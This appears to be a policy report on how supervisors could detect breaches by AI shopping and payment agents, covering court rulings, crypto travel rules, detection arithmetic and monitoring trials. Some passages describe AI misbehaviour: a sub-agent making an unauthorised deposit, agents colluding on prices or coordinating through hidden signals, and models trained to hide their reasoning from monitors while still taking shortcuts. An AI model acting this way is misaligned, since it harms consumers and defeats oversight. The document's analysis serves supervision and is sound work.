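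A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and an appeals court paused it within days. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw the injunction out. The outcome depended largely on where the software runs, as Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains:

1. Comet runs on the shopper's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would.
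2. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. The judges held that Perplexity's assistant is a tool and not a person, so the shopper, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason.

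The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind Amazon's customers, so a shopper might lose her account if her agent breaks them.

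Amazon asked the court to reconsider. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the ruling left deep uncertainty about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The August ruling therefore stands, and the case returns to the district court.

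If the café owner bought her grinder this way, neither the merchant's records nor the bank's would show that an agent took part. The best evidence would be the screenshots and instructions that passed through the operator's servers, if the operator kept them. But a supervisor would have no reason to ask for them.

The ruling may also influence how companies build agents. In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says that courts may now look closely at what the provider does, and that a provider who crosses some undefined line could become the legally responsible party. A cautious provider might respond by moving more of the work onto the shopper's computer. That could improve her privacy, but her computer would then hold the only detailed record.

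### The travel rule

Crypto firms' experience with the travel rule shows how slowly gaps in the record close. The rule requires these firms to obtain, keep and pass on the identities of the payer and payee with each transfer. It comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering and extended them to crypto firms in 2018 and 2019.

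In its latest survey, FATF (2026) found that 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83%) had passed a law to implement the rule, up from 73% a year earlier, and another 11 were working on one. But only 36, a third of the 109, had also issued a finding or directive or taken other supervisory action focused on the rule, about seven years after FATF set the standard. FATF suggests that many of the laws are too new for supervisors to have acted on them.

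A transfer between two countries needs the rule in both. Two of the 109 picked at random would both have the law about 70% of the time. The share of actual payments covered could be higher, because crypto trading is concentrated in a limited number of countries.

The rule also needs a firm to apply it. A transfer between two self-hosted wallets, whose users alone control the keys, involves no regulated firm, so nobody has to collect names or report suspicions. When a crypto firm's customer deals with a self-hosted wallet, the firm should still collect details of both parties, according to FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), but it may see little of what happens a few transfers later.

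Of 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of transfers between self-hosted wallets, 58 called it high. Yet only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect and assess data on how large this activity is. FATF also tried to measure it, but companies' figures differed too much to give a reliable total.

The sub-agent's 2p payment could easily fall into this gap. If its operator and the feed's seller both use self-hosted wallets, the travel rule doesn't apply to the payment. If the operator keeps its money with a crypto firm instead, that firm should find out who the seller is. Doing so would probably cost far more than 2p, so both parties could prefer self-hosted wallets even if they have nothing to hide.

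### Thresholds, borrowed identities and offshore firms

Reporting thresholds also leave small payments out of the record. The 11.64 million x402 payments counted on Base over 30 days totaled $639,049, so at most 639,049 of them could have been for a dollar or more. A one-dollar reporting threshold would therefore have excluded at least 94% of the payments, even if nobody had split payments to avoid it.

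Some people do split payments on purpose. In early 2025, a French crypto firm noticed a customer sending frequent small amounts to the same outside wallet for no obvious commercial or personal reason. The wallet was directly linked to addresses sanctioned for terrorist financing, and the firm reported the customer to the French authorities. FATF says the pattern suggests an attempt to stay below detection thresholds.

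Agents would make this kind of case harder to spot. Frequent small payments to the same wallet are a warning sign when a private customer makes them, but they are normal for a sub-agent that buys price data. In the French case, the history of the receiving wallet was the better clue, and it would remain useful if an agent made the payments.

False labels and extra identities often go together. FATF reports that offshore crypto firms have opened accounts at licensed firms while posing as private customers, and passed their own clients' transactions through them. These accounts traded far more than a private customer normally would, but the volumes were tiny compared with the licensed firm's total business. Criminals also frequently create new wallet addresses and abandon the old ones. ERC-8004 has thousands of placeholder registrations, which suggests that agent identities can be just as easy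 to create.

Shared identifiers can show that accounts are connected without proving who controls them. An Indian crypto firm found that several customers had logged in from the same device. According to FATF, the pattern came from Indians working in scam centres in Southeast Asia, who were sending wages home through the same payment provider. The Indian authorities blocked that provider, which had been operating illegally in the country. If the firm had assumed that one person owned all the accounts, it would have misread the pattern.

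Countries without strong rules attract both kinds of user. Some offshore crypto firms base themselves there to avoid checks on customers, which lowers their costs and lets them charge less. Their customers may only want the lower price. About a third of jurisdictions that license crypto firms (39 of 114) now extend the requirement to certain firms based abroad. A provider of buying agents could move offshore for the same reasons, and the café owner might know only that the subscription was cheaper.

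### How small gaps add up

The grinder purchase has five steps that a supervisor would want to see: the mandate, the handover to the sub-agent, the 2p payment, the £580 order and the £580 payment. If each participant records 90% of its steps, and the gaps occur independently, the chance that all five records exist is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Only 59% of purchases would have a complete chain. Longer chains do worse:

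| Share of steps recorded | Complete five-step chains | Complete ten-step chains |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

For nine in ten five-step chains to be complete, each participant would have to record about 98% of its steps.

Real gaps are unlikely to be independent. If a tenth of purchases went through ordinary websites and left no agent records, while everyone recorded the rest perfectly, 90% of chains would be complete. At the other extreme, if no purchase had more than one gap, 50% would be complete.

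Capturing 90% of chains in full and missing the rest entirely sounds better than having chains with single records missing, but it may be worse for a supervisor. An auditor who sees a chain with one missing record at least knows to ask for it. When whole chains are missing, a supervisor could report that every chain it holds is complete and be unaware of a tenth of the market.

Deliberate evasion also makes the average misleading. The sub-agent's operator has little reason to hide the 2p payment but good reason to hide the £50 deposit that it had no authority to pay. Even if 98% of all steps were on record, the missing 2% could contain most of the breaches.

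### When it pays to stay on the record

A participant has a reason to use the recorded protocol when:

acceptance + dispute rights + liability protection > fees + delay + exposure

Each term is a monetary value relative to the best unrecorded alternative. Acceptance is the benefit of being able to deal with more sellers, buyers or banks. Exposure is the cost of what the records reveal to others, such as competitors or the police.

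Suppose a merchant offers a café owner £8 off a £580 grinder if her agent pays by direct transfer outside the protocol. She thinks there's a 2% chance that the grinder will be faulty or never arrive, in which case the protocol would let her recover the full price. That right is worth £11.60 to her, so she should refuse the discount. If she expected to win only half her disputes, it would be worth £5.80 and she should accept. An agent told to find the lowest price might accept the discount without asking her.

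By the same calculation, if the price feed has a 2% chance of being bad, the right to dispute a 2p payment for it is worth only 0.04p. Almost any extra fee or delay would outweigh that. Tiny payments will therefore stay on the record only if recording them adds almost no fee or delay, or if sellers insist on it.

A mandate would help a large retailer defend itself when a customer denies having placed an order. But agents bypass the advertisements and sponsored listings that human shoppers see. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. If a retailer expects to lose £3 of advertising income on each agent purchase and save £1 in disputes, it will prefer to keep outside agents away, however good their records are.

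A retailer that refuses AI agents may still have customers who want to use them. If it refuses declared agents and can't recognise disguised ones, any remaining agent purchases will be unrecorded. The retailer could avoid this by charging agents for access or selling them clearly marked advertising, which would give it its own reason to prefer agents that identify themselves.

**A launderer** has no use for dispute rights, because complaining would draw attention, and exposure could mean prison. No plausible cut in fees would make up for that risk. Acceptance is the only term on the left that might matter, because a launderer eventually has to exchange crypto for ordinary money or goods. Investigators therefore trace transfers to the points where money leaves the crypto system.

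Launderers adapt when their funds are frozen. FATF describes a financial conglomerate based in Cambodia that laundered at least $4 billion. After the issuer of a stablecoin, a token designed to hold a steady value, froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the conglomerate, the conglomerate launched its own dollar stablecoin and marketed it as impossible to freeze. Such a token is useful only if others accept it. FATF has found cases in which criminals bought prohibited goods with stablecoins without converting them to ordinary money, though it has little data on how common this is. As more merchants accept payment from any wallet, launderers need banks less.

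### Duties on banks, merchants and wallet firms

Banks are well placed to act against firms that refuse to follow the rules. When offshore crypto firms have ignored regulators, some countries have restricted their access to domestic banks and payment firms, removed their apps from app stores or prosecuted them. A country could treat a provider of unrecorded agents similarly.

Banks are less useful for policing single purchases. A rule requiring a mandate for every agent payment would affect only the agents a bank can recognise, which are mostly the honest ones. If the café owner's declared agent had to wait a day for extra checks while a disguised agent paid at once, the rule would encourage people to disguise their agents.

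A duty on merchants to accept agents may therefore have to come before a duty to record them. The rule could require a merchant to serve any agent that signs its requests and presents a valid mandate, unless the merchant has a stated reason to refuse. Retailers that depend on advertising would object strongly, with some justification, since the duty would force them to serve customers on terms they didn't choose. A milder rule would require merchants only to publish their refusal policies. This would expose the many refusals that currently appear in no policy, and developers could at least challenge them.

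Wallet firms have the most developed set of duties. FATF lists several approaches to self-hosted wallets, including caps on transfers, checks on who owns the wallet and outright bans. Singapore expects crypto firms to consider allowing only transfers between a customer's own accounts and wallets. Such a limit makes it harder to send money straight from a crypto firm to a stranger, but it could lead the sub-agent's operator to move £50 to its own self-hosted wallet and make thousands of 2p payments from there, where the firm can't see them as easily.

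The token's issuer is another point of control. x402 payments usually use USDC, and FATF notes that USDC's issuer can freeze tokens even in a self-hosted wallet. Freezing is a drastic response to a disputed price feed, but a supervisor investigating serious fraud could contact the issuer. This wouldn't help with a stablecoin designed to resist freezing.

### Comparing records and assigning liability

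Collecting both sides' records could fill many accidental gaps. If the two parties to each step independently record it 90% of the time, both miss it 1% of the time. The share of five-step chains recorded in full then rises from 59% with one side's records to 95% with both. The improvement is much smaller if both parties rely on the same faulty software, and it disappears if they agree to leave out the same steps.

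Comparing the provider's and merchant's reports could also expose some disguised agents. If the provider reported the grinder order as an agent's purchase and the merchant reported it as a person's, the two reports would have the same order number but different labels. This requires the provider to report honestly, so it would catch careless labelling more often than deliberate deception. Agents might also coordinate through hidden signals in ordinary-looking messages, and even a complete set of records could miss that coordination.

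The remaining option is to make whoever accepts an unrecorded agent bear the loss if something goes wrong. If the merchant offering the £8 discount had to refund the café owner whenever a purchase without a mandate failed, and 2% of them did, it would expect to lose £11.44 per sale in refunds (2% of the £572 she paid). Adding the discount, it would need to save more than £19.44 per sale to come out ahead.

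A merchant may not know it is dealing with an agent. If it were liable anyway, it might block anyone whose browsing looked automated, including some human customers. If it were liable only when it knew, it would have a reason not to check. A workable rule might hold the merchant liable when an agent declared itself and the merchant ignored the missing mandate, and the operator liable when it disguised the agent. The operator always knows whether its software is an agent, but some operators, such as a two-person start-up abroad, may not be able to pay.

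Liability also relies on someone who has lost money and is willing to say so, like the café owner with a faulty grinder. A launderer and a merchant who are both happy with their deal have no reason to complain, so the duties on banks, wallet firms and token issuers would still have to cover those cases.

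## Testing what a supervisor could detect

Even if the supervisor receives every record of the café owner's purchase, those records are mixed in with millions from purchases in which nobody did anything wrong. Three measures describe how well a method finds breaches. Recall is the share of real breaches that the method flags, precision is the share of its alerts that point to a real breach, and delay is the time between a breach and the alert.

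The ratings below are estimates that assume firms hand over complete and honest records. Gaps in those records would lower every rating.

| Harm | Records needed | Level | Likely success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate breach | Mandate, delegation limits, cancellations, order and payment, all with times | Case | High for amounts, dates and listed goods; low for poor judgement |
| Impersonation | Signed requests; a list linking keys to operators | Case | High for an unknown key; low for a stolen one |
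| Biased steering by an agent's provider | Rejected offers, referral fees and choices over hundreds of purchases | Firm | High with the rejected offers; low without them |
| Laundering | Payments across many firms; confirmed past cases | Market | Medium |
| Price coordination | Offers, prices and sellers' costs over time | Market | Medium for noticing high prices; low for proving coordination |
| Discrimination | Decisions and prices, with the group each customer belongs to | Firm and market | High with group data; low without it |
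| Many agents acting alike | Orders with times, operators, principals and model versions | Market | Medium afterwards; low in advance |

### Breaches that software can check

Mandate breaches are the easiest to find because software can check each purchase's price, date and product against the terms written in the mandate. If firms also record cancellations and the limits on sub-agents, the same kind of check would catch a purchase made after a cancellation or the sub-agent's £50 deposit.

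Most false alarms here would come from bad data. Suppose one mandate in 1,000 mixes up pounds and pence, so the software reads £600 as £6 and flags a lawful purchase. In a market with 10 million purchases a day, this mistake could produce 10,000 false alarms. A supervisor could fix it by correcting the format.

The rating drops when the mandate is open to interpretation. If the owner asked for a grinder "suitable for a busy café" and the agent bought one built for a home kitchen, a supervisor cannot tell from any field in the record whether the purchase met the request.

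Under AP2, impersonation is easy to detect when a stranger signs with a different key, because the signature check fails at once. If a thief has stolen the right key, the check passes and the supervisor has only indirect clues, such as an unfamiliar delivery address or two orders placed at the same moment from different machines. Detection is harder still when a fake shopping service persuades the owner to sign a mandate in its favour, because every signature is genuine.

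### The arithmetic of rare breaches

For the other harms, there is no rule that software can apply to a single purchase, so a supervisor would need a detector that scores transactions and flags the suspicious ones. Suppose agents make 10 million transactions a day, of which 1,000 are breaches. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags only 1% of lawful transactions.

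| | Transactions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 1,000 | 900 |
| Lawful | 9,999,000 | 99,990 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,890 |

Precision is 900 / 100,890, or 0.9%. More than 99 alerts in every 100 are false, even though the detector sounds accurate.

If a person needs ten minutes to review each alert, one day's alerts take about 16,800 hours to review, which would occupy 2,100 people for an eight-hour day. Agents also shop at weekends, so a supervisor whose staff work five days a week would need more than 2,900 people.

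A detector sensitive enough to catch all 1,000 breaches would raise precision only to 0.99%. Cutting false alarms would help much more, but for half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 lawful transactions to about one in 11,000.

A supervisor could also score operators instead of transactions, because one bad operator may be behind many breaches. Suppose 20 of 2,000 operators break the rules. A detector with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate would flag 18 bad operators and about 20 good ones, a precision of about 48%. Three or four investigators could work through that list in a few weeks.

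### What a random sample can do

A supervisor that only wants to know how common a breach is can draw a random sample. If a breach occurs once in 1,000 transactions, the chance that a sample of 3,000 contains at least one is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.95

As a rule of thumb, the sample size must be three divided by the breach rate. Reviewing 3,000 records at ten minutes each would take one person 500 hours, or about 63 working days.

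The market in the previous example has a lower rate, one breach in 10,000. A sample of 3,000 records would have only a 26% chance of containing a breach, and the supervisor would need about 30,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Reviewers also miss some breaches, and if they recognise only 80% of the ones they look at, each sample has to be a quarter larger.

If a supervisor finds no breaches in a sample of 3,000 records, it can conclude with 95% confidence that breaches occur in fewer than one transaction in 1,000. With 10 million transactions a day, there could still be almost 10,000 breaches daily.

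Sampling is much better for privacy than collecting everyone's records. If operators registered a hash of each transaction in a transparency log, the supervisor could pick entries at random and request only those records, and operators could not substitute cleaner ones. If the supervisor drew 3,000 records from a day's 10 million transactions, the chance that it would open the café owner's grinder order is about one in 3,300.

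However, a sample catches very few offenders. A sample of 30,000 from that day would contain three of the 1,000 breaches on average, so the other 997 victims would still depend on complaints or alerts.

### Steering by an agent's provider

Sampling works better when a harm affects many purchases a little. One example is the provider whose agents, steered by referral fees, spend an average of £30 more than the cheapest suitable offer. The gap varies widely between purchases, with a standard deviation of, say, £100. In a random sample of 400 purchases, the standard error of the average is:

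£100 / √400 = £5

With four hundred records, the supervisor would expect a 95% confidence interval of roughly £20 to £40. That range is clearly above zero, so the supervisor could detect a bias that nobody could prove from the café owner's purchase alone.

This is why the rating is high, but it depends on whether the records include rejected offers and on what "suitable" means. A more expensive merchant might deliver sooner or offer a longer guarantee, so the fairest comparison uses offers for the same product on the same terms. The supervisor could also replay purchases in a copy of the agent, with the same offers but no referral fees, and see whether the choices change. It would have to replay each purchase several times because an AI model's answers can vary between runs.

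A provider could defeat both tests if its agents never contacted merchants that don't pay, because those merchants would then never make an offer. A supervisor could check for this by sending the same request through several providers and comparing the results, much as consumer groups use mystery shoppers.

### Project Hertha and Project Aurora

The best evidence on finding crime in payment data comes from two experiments with artificial transactions. *Project Hertha*, a June 2025 report by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested whether a payment system could spot laundering that individual banks miss. Banks know their customers well but see only their part of a chain of payments, whereas a payment system's data covers the whole chain but contains much less about the people in it.

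The project's team trained AI models on anonymised bank data to generate a year of payments in an imaginary Britain. The simulated data covered 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions. The team then planted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, such as collecting money from many accounts into one and quickly spreading it out again. About 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were illicit.

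The team trained detection models on labelled examples of seven types of scheme from the first nine months, then tested them on the last three months. It withheld examples of the other three types from training to test how well the models detected new schemes. The payment system's model received only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, and codes for the sender and recipient. Every method flagged the 1% of accounts it scored as riskiest.

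| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The payment system detected illicit accounts almost as well as the banks with far less information, which suggests that a short report with codes instead of names can be useful. Combining the two found five more illicit accounts in every hundred, an improvement the BIS Innovation Hub calls material but small. The gain was greatest for schemes spread across many accounts at different banks, and small or absent for schemes that mixed cash with different types of payment.

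Labelled past cases greatly improved detection. A model that had no labelled examples and looked for unusual accounts found only 6% of the illicit ones, and 92% to 95% of its alerts were false. The model with examples found 39%. A supervisor of agents would start with few confirmed cases, so its early results would probably be closer to 6%. Banks also had to report the outcome of each investigation to the payment system so that its model could keep learning.

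The results also show a trade-off between recall and precision. When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the alerts were false, but the published figures imply that it caught only about 9% of the illicit accounts. Lowering the threshold raised that share to 51%, but nearly three-quarters of the alerts were then false.

The BIS Innovation Hub's earlier *Project Aurora* (2023) compared what detectors could find when each bank saw only its own data, when one body saw a whole country's payments, and when one body saw payments across borders. The Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2* reports that the artificial data covered six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts.

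Conventional rules, applied bank by bank, caught at most 25% of the launderers. The best model, a neural network that learns from the connections between accounts, caught about 80% when it had cross-border data. Compared with the rules, machine-learning models produced about 40% fewer false alarms when applied bank by bank, and about 75% fewer when applied to data from a whole country.

Aurora's results look much better than Hertha's, but its conditions were easier. All institutions used the same data format, no fields were missing, no scheme lasted more than 14 days, and launderers never changed their methods. Agent records currently lack both a common format and complete fields. In both projects, people also designed the schemes that the models had to find, and real launderers may behave differently. The BIS Innovation Hub concluded that real-world trials were essential.

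Hertha's artificial customers were people, and the project did not model business accounts. A model trained on people's habits might flag the sub-agent, which makes hundreds of tiny payments at all hours, and miss a launderer who imitates it. Laundering therefore rates as medium even with good data.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing software can learn to keep prices high without being programmed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two simple learning programs in a simulated market. In every round, each program picked one of 15 prices based only on the prices from the round before. The programs could not send each other messages, and their only goal was profit. They learned by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of rounds.

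The researchers measured the result on a scale from competition to monopoly:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The programs typically achieved a gain of 70% to 90%. If merchants would earn £40 per grinder under full competition and £90 as a monopoly, a gain of 80% means they earn £80. The gain shrank as more sellers joined, but it was still above 50% with four.

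To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices returned to their earlier level. Each program had learned that undercutting the other was unprofitable. Human cartels enforce their agreements in the same way, but these programs had no agreement for a supervisor to find.

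Programs of this type learn too slowly to do the same in most real markets. Agents built on language models learn faster because their training already covers a good deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4, now an old model, set prices in a similar simulated market. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how far prices rose, which is a reason for operators to keep those instructions on file.

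Financial trading could have the same problem. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that learned how aggressively to use private information. The traders became more cautious than competing traders would be, which kept their profits high, again without communicating. Some had learned to punish rivals for trading aggressively, while others had merely learned to avoid aggressive strategies after a few bad experiences. A supervisor that looked only for punishment would miss the second group.

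*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) also provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to the competition authority. Nobody had a list of the stations that used pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. In an earlier version of the study, the rise began about a year after adoption.

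The German study is encouraging for central reporting because researchers found the pattern in routine price data. However, they also used wholesale costs, without which the higher prices might only have reflected more expensive wholesale fuel. For grinders, a supervisor would need to know what merchants paid for their stock, and no agent protocol records that.

Even a supervisor that knows the costs may see only prices that look lawful. When one merchant cuts its price and the others follow, they could be punishing it or competing with it. Researchers can use the forced price cut to tell the two apart in a simulation because they control everything else. A supervisor could try the same test on copies of merchants' selling agents, but it would need the software as well as the records. So records could help a supervisor notice that something is wrong, but they would rarely prove what it is.

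### Discrimination that no single check finds

Each agent in a group can follow its own rules while the group discriminates against some people. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) demonstrated this in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, using 200 simulated components of a lending system. All three work at Santander bank's AI laboratory, but they used no real lending data.

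The applicants came from two groups that were equally creditworthy. One group had short credit histories, as recent immigrants often do, so the system's estimates for its members were less certain. Each component marked applicants down for uncertainty:

score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

Suppose two applicants, one with a long history and one with a short history, both have an estimate of 0.5, caution is 0.3 and the pass mark is 0.35. The study's uncertainty is 0.30 for long histories and 0.65 for short ones, so the first applicant scores 0.41 and gets the loan, while the second scores 0.305 and doesn't.

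The check on each component tested only whether it treated applicants with the same score the same way, and every component passed every time. Meanwhile, the components were all responding to a shared signal about losses and growing more cautious. Over 400 steps, the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41.

When a monitor tracked the overall gap and restricted the most cautious components, the gap stayed at 5.2 points. But the monitor could measure the gap directly and without delay, and it had data on everyone's group membership. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the rule idealised and do not estimate what it would cost a bank. Their simulation shows that the problem can occur but does not measure how common it is.

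A supervisor with group data could easily detect a gap like this. If about half of applicants succeed, it would need roughly 1,600 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, but only about 20 from each group for a difference of 41 points. It would still have to judge whether any difference it found had a legitimate explanation.

Agent records don't contain group data such as ethnicity, and adding it to every purchase would create a serious privacy risk. A safer method is to send pairs of test applicants who differ in only one respect and compare how agents treat them. Researchers have long used such pairs to study discrimination in housing and hiring. With agents, the supervisor could send hundreds of pairs cheaply, though the agents might recognise a test and behave better.

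### Many agents acting alike

Agents that run on the same model can make the same mistake at the same time. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) argues that the effect of agents on a market depends less on how clever they are than on how similar they are, how closely their decisions are tied to trades, and how much infrastructure they share. The framework also includes how much supervisors can see. It is theoretical, and Gong doesn't claim to have tested all of it.

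A standard formula shows why similarity matters. If each of n agents misjudges a price with standard deviation σ, and their errors have correlation ρ, the average error across the group has a standard deviation of:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If 3,000 agents make independent errors, those errors nearly cancel, and the error in their average is about 2% of one agent's error. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the figure is 45%, and adding more agents hardly reduces it.

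A supervisor could look for the effect of a model update by comparing agents' current behavior with their normal behavior. The second simulation by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tested such a monitor. Its score is 1 when the mix of decisions matches the expected mix and 0 when the two have nothing in common. For example, if buying agents normally accept 20% of first offers and an update raises this to 40%, the score falls to about 0.965. With 400 decisions, even this small drop is well beyond what chance would produce.

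In the simulation, agents first shifted between harmless types of action and later began to take a prohibited one. The monitor raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before the violation became visible, while a monitor that tracked only the prohibited action gave 12 steps' notice. The researchers designed the drift in that order, so the result doesn't show that there would be any warning before real failures.

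An unusual mix of decisions can also have an innocent cause, such as a sale or a holiday. The model version in each record would help a supervisor tell the difference. If half of the agents had the update and only those agents accepted more first offers, the update would be the likely cause. This comparison works only after the change has affected enough purchases, and it fails if every agent gets the update on the same day, so the rating is medium at best.

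### AI-assisted supervision

Mills wants the FCA to use AI to handle this volume of evidence, in what he calls an "agentic supervisory model". Today, firms assemble evidence and submit returns, and supervisors read them and ask follow-up questions. Under his proposal, the FCA's own agents would sort the submissions, test the evidence against the rules, draft requests for more information and keep a log of open issues.

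The proposal limits what these agents may do. Mills describes five roles for the human, from operator, who uses AI as a tool, to observer, who watches AI act within set limits. The FCA would allow only the first four, up to approver, who authorises actions the AI prepares.

For risks that span several firms, other tools would monitor complaints, prices and trading data in near real time. Firms would have to supply timely data in a common structure, and Mills recommends studying that data layer more closely before the FCA's agents start communicating with firms' agents at scale. Large firms could probably start sooner than small ones, which might need simpler interfaces. The FCA would also have to decide how serious a problem must be before it acts, or better monitoring could discourage firms from taking reasonable risks.

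Some authorities already use simpler tools. *Innovative technology in financial supervision (suptech)* (Broeders and Prenio, 2018) describes an Australian system that takes live feeds from the country's share markets and alerts staff to anomalies. In the US, the SEC has used machine learning to search investment advisers' filings for signs of misconduct. Scott Bauguess, then a senior SEC economist, said in a 2017 speech that the tool was five times better than random at finding language that might merit a referral to enforcement. He warned of false alarms and stressed that people still had to judge what the tool found.

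AI could reduce the number of alerts that people have to review. Suppose an agent reviews all 100,890 daily alerts and closes 95% of the false ones, but also wrongly closes 5% of the real ones, missing 45 breaches a day. People would have about 5,850 alerts left to review, which would take about 120 reviewers instead of 2,100. Precision would rise to about 15%.

Firms are starting to use AI to monitor their own staff for misconduct. A-Team Insight's *Insights from the Mills Review for Wholesale Surveillance* gives the example of an alert for the phrase "tweak the contract" in a conversation about a kitchen renovation. Shield, which sells the software, says its AI agent can close such an alert and record the reason, and a reviewer can reopen it later or check a random sample. It says other agents look for problems that raised no alert.

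Closing an alert is also a decision, and it gives an agent more power than writing a summary does. If the FCA's agents may only prepare decisions, a person would have to approve closures, at least in batches. Reviewers could check the quality of closures by reopening a sample. In the example, about one closed alert in 2,100 is a real breach, so they would need to reopen roughly 6,300 alerts for a 95% chance of finding a breach.

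### What an agent's written reasons are worth

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text is a weak substitute for the missing record of why the agent chose a merchant. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. Such monitors typically read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that article, found that some of these properties were weakening faster than expected.

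Training can also teach a model to hide its reasons. If developers penalise a model for writing about the shortcuts it takes, it may stop mentioning them but keep taking them.

The same thing could happen if a supervisor fined operators whenever their agents' recorded reasons mentioned a referral fee. Operators would have an incentive to train the agents not to mention the fees, and the agents might go on favouring the same merchants. It would be wiser to base penalties on what agents do and to treat the written reasons as a lead. A mention of the fee justifies a closer look, but a reason such as "best value for a busy café" doesn't show that the fee had no influence. Comparing the choice with the rejected offers, or rerunning it without the fee, would provide better evidence.

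### A trial with planted breaches

A supervisor could measure how much it would detect before requiring firms to change anything. It would recruit a few agent providers, merchants and payment firms and ask for a month of their records, with codes in place of names. The trial could then run as follows:

1. One team plants 400 breaches, 100 each of four kinds: purchases after a cancellation, payments by a sub-agent beyond its limits, orders signed with a stolen key, and small payments that together launder a larger sum. It makes some of them as real test purchases, at the supervisor's expense, and inserts the rest into the data.
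2. A second team looks for them. It doesn't know how many there are, and it has seen examples of only three of the four kinds.
3. The second team works with the staff and the time that a real supervisor would have.
4. An independent referee compares its findings with the list of planted breaches.

If the team finds 300 of the 400, recall is 75%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. For each kind separately, the margin would be 8 or 9 points. The kind without examples needs its own figure because a method may do much worse without them, as happened in Hertha.

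Precision is easier to get wrong. If half of the transactions in a test set are breaches, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has a precision of 98.9%. On the live market, with one breach in 10,000 transactions, the same detector has a precision of 0.9%. The supervisor should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic and calculate precision at a realistic rate of breaches. Reviewers would also have to check a sample of the alerts that match no planted breach, because some might be real breaches.

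To measure delay, the trial would record when each breach happened, when the alert came and when a person confirmed it. Some harms take a minimum time to detect, however fast the software is. If a steering test needs 400 comparable purchases and the provider's agents make 40 a day, the supervisor has to wait ten days.

Steering and price coordination need separate tests. To test for steering, a volunteer provider could secretly favour one merchant in a copy of its system, run on past requests and offers so that no customer pays more. To test for coordination, the supervisor could build a simulated market in which some merchants' agents have learned to keep prices high and others compete, then ask the second team to tell them apart.

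The supervisor could then repeat the search with a different field removed from the records each time. If the team finds 90 of the 100 sub-agent payments with the trace identifier and 10 without it, the protocol should carry that identifier. If removing the model version doesn't change the results of any test, including the test for agents acting alike, firms could keep that field in their own logs.

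## Who could require it, and through which laws and standards

A trial with planted breaches could show a supervisor which records it needs. To get those records from firms that don't volunteer them, the supervisor would need a law, a licence condition or a standard that firms have a reason to follow. Several laws already require firms to record what their software does, but few would apply to the transaction involving the café owner's grinder.

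### What the law already asks firms to record

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit logging duty. A high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and the companies that supply and use it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The listed high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not shopping. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

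Even then, firms will have to work out most of what to log themselves. The Act specifies log fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features.

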